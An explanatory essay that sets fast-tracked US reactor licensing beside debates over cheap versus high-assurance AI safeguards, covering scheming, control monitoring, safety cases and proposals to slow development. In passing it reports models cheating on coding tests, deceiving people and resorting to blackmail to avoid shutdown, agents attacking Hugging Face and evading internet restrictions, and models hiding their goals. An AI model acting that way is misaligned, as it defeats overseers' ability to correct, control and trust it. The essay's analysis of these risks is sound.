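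The department also let developers of experimental reactors seek exemption from the usual environmental review. It says it will use previous reviews of similar technologies when it analyzes each reactor. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the designs had existed mostly on paper and therefore needed a more rigorous review, according to Common Dreams' *'Making America Unsafe Again'*. One reason for a lighter review is that small reactors at low power contain much less radioactive material than a power plant. But the exemption is not limited to zero-power tests, and can also cover siting, operation and decommissioning.

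In January 2026, NPR reported that the administration had rewritten nuclear safety directives and shared them with the companies but not the public. The lighter requirements may be adequate for small test reactors, but outsiders could not judge that without seeing them. The FAA, by contrast, had published the compensating evidence it required for the 777.

An NRC rule completed on 22 October 2026 lets companies use analyses and test data from Energy Department and military reactors in commercial licence applications. Applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. This is the right condition to set, and the differences vary widely. Last Energy's planned test reactor in Texas has the same full-scale core as its commercial design, while the Westinghouse test reactor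 is a one-fifth-scale model.

The NRC has also set limits of 18, 12 or 6 months for hearings in which opponents contest an application. A hearing will start soon after the NRC admits an objection, instead of after the staff's technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Holding the hearing during the review saves time without removing a check, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. In November, the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that gives it independent advice.

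### The case for speed

Supporters of the pilot programme argue that it produces evidence that was hard to get under the old system. According to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, many nuclear developers went almost directly from a paper design to a full-scale commercial plant, so they found problems when fixing them was most expensive. If a quick authorisation lets a developer build a small reactor first, the NRC will later have real measurements to review. The article also says the July milestone does not make the reactors commercial products.

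Other supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and Valar, told the NRC that its traditional licensing was slow and expensive. Delay can also reduce safety. Faibish and Stanek point out that developers typically design new fuels with better safety margins, so slow qualification keeps older fuels in use longer. While a low-carbon plant waits for approval, other power stations have to supply the electricity.

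Whether a shorter deadline reduces safety depends on how reviewers used the time they had before. Suppose ten reviewers used to take 36 months to review an application. If they spent 18 of those months waiting for documents and hearings, an 18-month deadline need not remove any work. If they spent only six months waiting, they did 300 reviewer-months of work, and the NRC would need about 17 reviewers to finish it in 18 months.

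The NRC has been losing reviewers, whereas the FAA put extra staff time into the 777. A ProPublica investigation, published in Grist as *DOGE goes nuclear*, found that more than 400 people have left the NRC since Trump took office, with especially heavy losses in the teams that handle reactor safety. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

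### The critics' case

Critics are mainly concerned about the NRC's independence. In June 2025, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. At a meeting that summer, an Energy Department lawyer told colleagues to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told ProPublica that the agency is no longer an independent regulator and that its safety culture is under threat.

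The Energy Department adds to this concern because it both promotes the new reactors and approves their tests. Critics of the NRC's October rule fear that the department's judgments will carry over into commercial licences. In Common Dreams' *Coalition Rips Trump Plan to 'Rubber-Stamp' Nuclear Reactors as Dangerous and Illegal*, Tim Judson of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an advocacy group, calls the arrangement a "regulatory tunnel" around the NRC's safety rules. Other opponents pointed out that some military data may be classified, and that the acceptable level of risk differs between test reactors and commercial plants. The NRC replied that it will still review every application independently and that the safety requirements remain the same, and it added a passage to the rule to confirm this.

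An early test of these promises came in November 2026, when the NRC approved, ahead of schedule, the construction of four reactors beside a chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. Nobody has built this design in the United States. Lyman (2026), in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, called the decision a "reckless approval". Finishing early does not by itself show that the NRC missed anything, since an efficient review would also finish early. Lyman objects more specifically that the reactors have no containment, the heavy structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

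Developers of such reactors rely instead on TRISO fuel, tiny grains of uranium inside layers of carbon and ceramic that trap the products of fission. A government programme has been qualifying TRISO by largely conventional methods since 2002. Mark-0 and Ward 250 were built quickly, but they also use TRISO, so their safety depends in large part on that slow research.

### Shortening a test and shortening a review

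Researchers can use the pellet formula to identify which features of a normal pin a thinner one reproduces and which it doesn't. They can measure the effect of the differences with control pins, and the full-scale demonstration gives them another chance to catch an error. There is no comparable formula for an 18-month deadline, which limits review time without specifying which work the reviewers should leave out. Nor does a second team review an application at the old speed as a control.

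The NRC could create a rough control from its own records. For each past application, it could count the safety-related design changes that came out of the review and note when reviewers first raised the problem behind each one. If they raised nearly all of the problems in the first 18 months, that would be good evidence that the rest of the review time added little. If they raised many later, the NRC would know which checks took longest and could start them earlier or assign more people to them. Having a separate team do a few complete reviews without a deadline would be a better test, but a more expensive one.

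The two shortcuts could also make each other riskier. A developer might bring the NRC a fuel qualified in five years, for a reactor that depends on that fuel to contain an accident. An experienced reviewer would ask whether the accelerated tests gave the cladding or coating its full neutron dose and ran long enough for slow processes to occur. The NRC is less likely to ask these questions if it has fewer experienced reviewers and a fixed deadline.

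## Whether to settle for cheap safeguards when time is short

A company cannot run a commercial reactor in the United States without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when they have enough evidence of safety, and they may be racing one another when they do. Some researchers therefore want safety work to concentrate on measures cheap enough for a hurried developer to adopt. The full method would be a high-assurance safety case, which would show that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. Supporters of cheap measures do not claim to match that assurance, but they argue that a modest safeguard does more good if companies use it than a better one they won't pay for.

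### Why high-assurance safety cases are unlikely

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that if companies build AI within four years that beats the best human experts at virtually every task people can do remotely, they have less than a 20% chance of succeeding in making high-assurance safety cases. He suggests that such a case might have to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

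One obstacle is that someone could steal the model and run it without its safeguards, so the developer would have to protect it against the highest-priority hacking operations of the most capable states. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage that within four years, especially without crippling its own productivity.

The other main obstacle is ruling out scheming. Suppose that all the evidence about it looks favourable, which Greenblatt considers about 15% likely. He might then put the chance of scheming at 3%. To get below 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence strong enough to divide the odds by 13:

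0.03 / 0.97 ≈ 0.031

0.031 / 13 ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.24%

Some of that evidence might come from control, meaning safeguards designed to prevent harm even if the AI is scheming, such as having another model review everything it does. Greenblatt sees a 40% chance that control can't reduce the risk tenfold at a price a competitive company could pay. Even a tenfold reduction would leave a risk of about 0.3%, just above his limit. These figures are his judgments, and he warns that estimates of scheming depend heavily on what people believed before they saw the evidence.

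Help from earlier AI systems might add about six years' worth of research, on his optimistic assumptions. But about five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold, and those systems would need their own safety cases.

Greenblatt also expects that no company would stop on its own until it could make such a case, because the pause would probably last many years and rivals would overtake it. He does not think a notably more careful company should usually pause in this situation, since it could use its AI to reduce the risk from its rivals' AI. But any company can believe it is the careful one, and Greenblatt expects less responsible companies to think in much the same way.

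The delays of 2026 fit his prediction so far. OpenAI has proposed safety documents for large training runs, but its pauses and Anthropic's lasted days or weeks, not years.

### What a hurried developer would pay for

Researchers use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make an AI system safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that this need not be money and is often performance. They give the extreme example of a rule against building anything more capable than the AI of 2010. The rule would prevent catastrophes if everyone obeyed it, but many developers would refuse because the safety tax is so high.

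Some safeguards are much more burdensome than others. Filtering out hazardous biology added less than 1% to training computation, while OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run a model. Giving up AI help would be a far greater burden. In an informal poll that Leike mentions in *Alignment is not solved*, managers of alignment teams were willing to lose 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

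We can compare safeguards by multiplying the share of the risk that each would remove by the chance that developers adopt it. Suppose that a cheap safeguard would remove 30% of the risk and has a 90% chance of adoption, while a full safety case would remove 95% and has a 10% chance:

0.9 × 0.3 = 27%

0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%

On these invented figures, the cheap safeguard is the better choice. The full safety case becomes the better choice if its chance of being adopted rises above about 28%.

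A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that researchers overestimate this chance. Employees of AI companies are reluctant to say how short a delay their employer would tolerate, because an honest answer would make the company sound reckless. Safety advocates outside the companies avoid discussing cheap measures because they fear making low standards acceptable. Some also hope that demanding expensive safeguards will make companies more willing to accept moderate ones. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, since it concerns what people don't say.

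One researcher wrote a plan for a company that expects AI to match its top researchers by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. At a minimum, the plan aims to prevent theft of the model and ensure that the first AI that greatly accelerates alignment research is not successfully scheming. The company would keep the model's written reasoning readable and monitor both that reasoning and the model's actions.

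Some of that monitoring uses linear probes, which combine measurements of a model's internal activity into a single score, for example for signs of deception. A developer could run thousands of probes with little extra computation, but someone has to collect good examples and set each probe's alarm threshold so that it catches real problems without going off constantly. Readable reasoning helps only if it reflects why the model acts as it does. The plan's author agreed with a commenter that common sense cannot establish this, and suggested experiments such as altering the reasoning to see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

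### Buying more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that companies instead slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Now that researchers can study these problems directly, he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

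Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One was that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so capabilities may improve faster than people can learn to control them. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a plan that begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. The evaluators do not slow development, but they let others verify a promise to slow down. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He also calls for laws that would include speed limits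 to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

If all the leading companies bear the same safety tax, none of them falls behind, which would remove Greenblatt's main reason for settling for less demanding safeguards. In 2025, Greenblatt also wrote that few AI companies had publicly said it might ever be good to slow down for safety. That has changed. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's essay.

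Governments have been less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so it cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown. Such restrictions may make American companies more willing to slow down, but they give China less reason to cooperate.

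Other critics call the essay marketing for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, or think pacing does not go nearly far enough. A commercial motive would not make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check whether Anthropic actually slows down. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's two concerns, because both arise inside AI companies before a release.

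Even a successful slowdown might not produce high-assurance safety cases. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Greenblatt thinks the pause would need to last many years. The extra time could still make better safeguards feasible.

### Learning from repeated failures

Other researchers think developers can keep correcting AI systems as problems appear. Early in 2025, Leike was worried because heavily trained models cheated on coding tests and deceived people, and most would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Simple remedies worked better than he feared. His essay *Alignment is not solved* says that Anthropic added training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and that its rate was close to zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

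Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, is more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes his view that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. He expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage, because training takes so much capital and progress has been smooth. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he describes himself as fairly but not fully convinced.

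If they are right, cheap safeguards may be enough for now, because developers will learn from each failure what to fix next. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this view, since nobody was hurt and OpenAI strengthened its security. But two months later, another agent got past its internet restrictions. Amodei also acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic, despite the good results Leike describes.

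Westover and Khandelwal, who co-wrote a post for Redwood Research's blog, object that correction removes only the misalignment people can detect. Suppose that 1% of the remaining aligned agents become undetectably misaligned in each round of correction, and that none of these ever change back. After 50 rounds, the share is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The developer would see no sign of this, because every agent that failed a check would already be gone. Better detectors would slow the process, but Westover and Khandelwal doubt that such detectors could stop it.

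In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. But he worries that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they may not be able to do this with a system much smarter than they are. Models that behave well for the wrong reasons have also been easy to catch, because they tend to write those reasons down.

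Hubinger worries most about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a company. This could reward a model for acquiring money and power, and for hiding its real goals so that nobody changes them. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from such training at 20–25%, and by late 2025 he thought developers had done too little of it to learn much about it. But he lowered his estimate of pretraining's danger from 5–10% to 1–5% after larger models did not show the problem.

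If Hubinger is right, recent successes are only limited evidence that cheap safeguards work. A fix that eliminates visible blackmail may do nothing about a model that hides its plans. He therefore wants researchers to work on the hard problems now, partly by planting hidden faults in models and testing which methods find or remove them.

### Whether cheap safeguards fail together

Developers can use several imperfect safeguards at once, an approach called defence in depth. As with the ten checks that shared a flaw, this helps much less if the safeguards fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. One condition is that developers will not pay the safety tax. The other six are:

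- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The table counts how many of these six apply to each technique, according to Dung and Mai's ratings.

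| Technique | How it works | Low safety tax? | Conditions that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People's ratings of answers guide training | Yes | 5 |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers using written principles | Yes | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Yes | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust a model's internal activity | Yes | 2 |
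| Scientist AI | An AI explains and predicts but pursues no goals | No | 0 (2 unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | People divide hard tasks into parts for AIs, then train on the results | No | 1 |

The three techniques at the top fit easily into the usual way of training language models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. The two expensive techniques at the bottom have few weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the top three is very risky, and suggest that publicly funded projects might pay for the expensive ones.

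Representation engineering needs few resources but has only two of the weaknesses, so safeguards don't fail together just because they need few resources. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share weaknesses mainly because they work in similar ways. A developer with little time could therefore look for low-resource safeguards that work differently from one another. Dung and Mai are interested in combining representation engineering with debate, because the only condition that affects both is bad behaviour in new situations.

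A fairly unreliable safeguard can be a good addition if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose that a developer's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. A new one fails only 5% of the time, but always when the old one has failed too, so the two together fail 5% of the time. Another fails 30% of the time, independently of the old one. The developer should choose the less reliable one, because that pair fails less often:

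0.1 × 0.3 = 3%

The ratings are judgments rather than experimental results, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. In their table, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Counting both would raise its number of failure modes from one to three, more than for representation engineering, which takes far fewer resources.

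The list of seven conditions also omits harmless further training, which matters in practice. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, such training quickly undid circuit breaking, which Dung and Mai treat as a form of representation engineering.

Researchers could test the ratings on small models with known faults. They would measure how often each technique fails and how often two fail together, then compare the joint failure rate with the product of the individual rates. Dung and Mai's table cannot replace such a test, because two techniques may share a weakness but fail at different levels of capability.

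### What safety engineers add

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the method behind it. Their complaint that such arguments start too late applies to the influential framework in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which includes arguments that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that claims a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two.

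Engineers in established industries start by listing hazards. They remove the ones they can, make the rest less likely or less severe, and track them in a hazard log. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop only when further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

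Under this principle, cheap safeguards are a minimum, and the developer must also consider expensive ones. But a developer in a race might count losing its lead as a drawback of a safeguard, and then almost any delay could look disproportionate. Someone other than the developer should therefore probably decide which drawbacks count.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes a different objection from Greenblatt, who worries that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe. He prefers risk analysis, and tests that could provide clear evidence of danger or help developers choose between techniques. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers already know this fault as "paper safety", and that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. The 737 MAX shows that established industries can still make this mistake.

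AI researchers can reply that they lack the stable designs and failure records that other industries rely on. The FAA could compare the 777 with earlier aircraft, and the developers of TRISO fuel have studied it since 2002. AI developers may replace a model within months, and its successor can fail in new ways. Attackers, and perhaps the model itself, may also try to defeat the safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* accepts that the most advanced AI presents "unique assurance challenges".

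Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods may not transfer to AI. That is a strong reason not to demand a precise failure rate, but a much weaker reason to reject hazard logs and named risk owners, which need no failure statistics. These also take little effort, so even a developer in a hurry could adopt them.

### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

An exchange about the short-deadline plan shows how easily people confuse an unacceptable risk of catastrophe with a likely catastrophe. The plan's author had written that any plan without the core measures would very likely end in catastrophe. A commenter replied that readable reasoning and monitoring alone would very likely stop the first AI that speeds up alignment research from scheming successfully. The author then agreed that his real claim was that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

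Evidence could settle many of the factual disputes. Researchers can observe how long companies delay when they find a problem, and can test whether control works against a model that is trying to evade it. But people who agree on the probabilities could still disagree about how much risk to take. The table compares estimates reported by Transformer with the 0.25% limit, though only roughly, because the estimates cover different outcomes.

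| Estimate | Risk | Compared with 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple: AI causes human extinction, even with no further progress on alignment | 5–8% | 20–32 times |
| Greenblatt: existential risk from misalignment, with international coordination and heavy investment in safety | 7% | 28 times |
| Amodei: things go "really, really badly" | 25% | 100 times |

Dalrymple's figure was an improvement on his earlier estimate of 40–50%. But someone who accepts his new estimate and Greenblatt's limit would still want developers to wait.

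Greenblatt chose a limit of 0.25% partly by weighing the risk against the lives that might be lost during a delay, and is sympathetic to a limit as high as 1%. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. On the extreme assumption that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean that many more deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today would then wait a year only if waiting reduced the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations would wait for a much smaller reduction.

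Companies may accept far more risk than either of them. Greenblatt thinks companies would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year. Over ten years, that would compound to about 40%.
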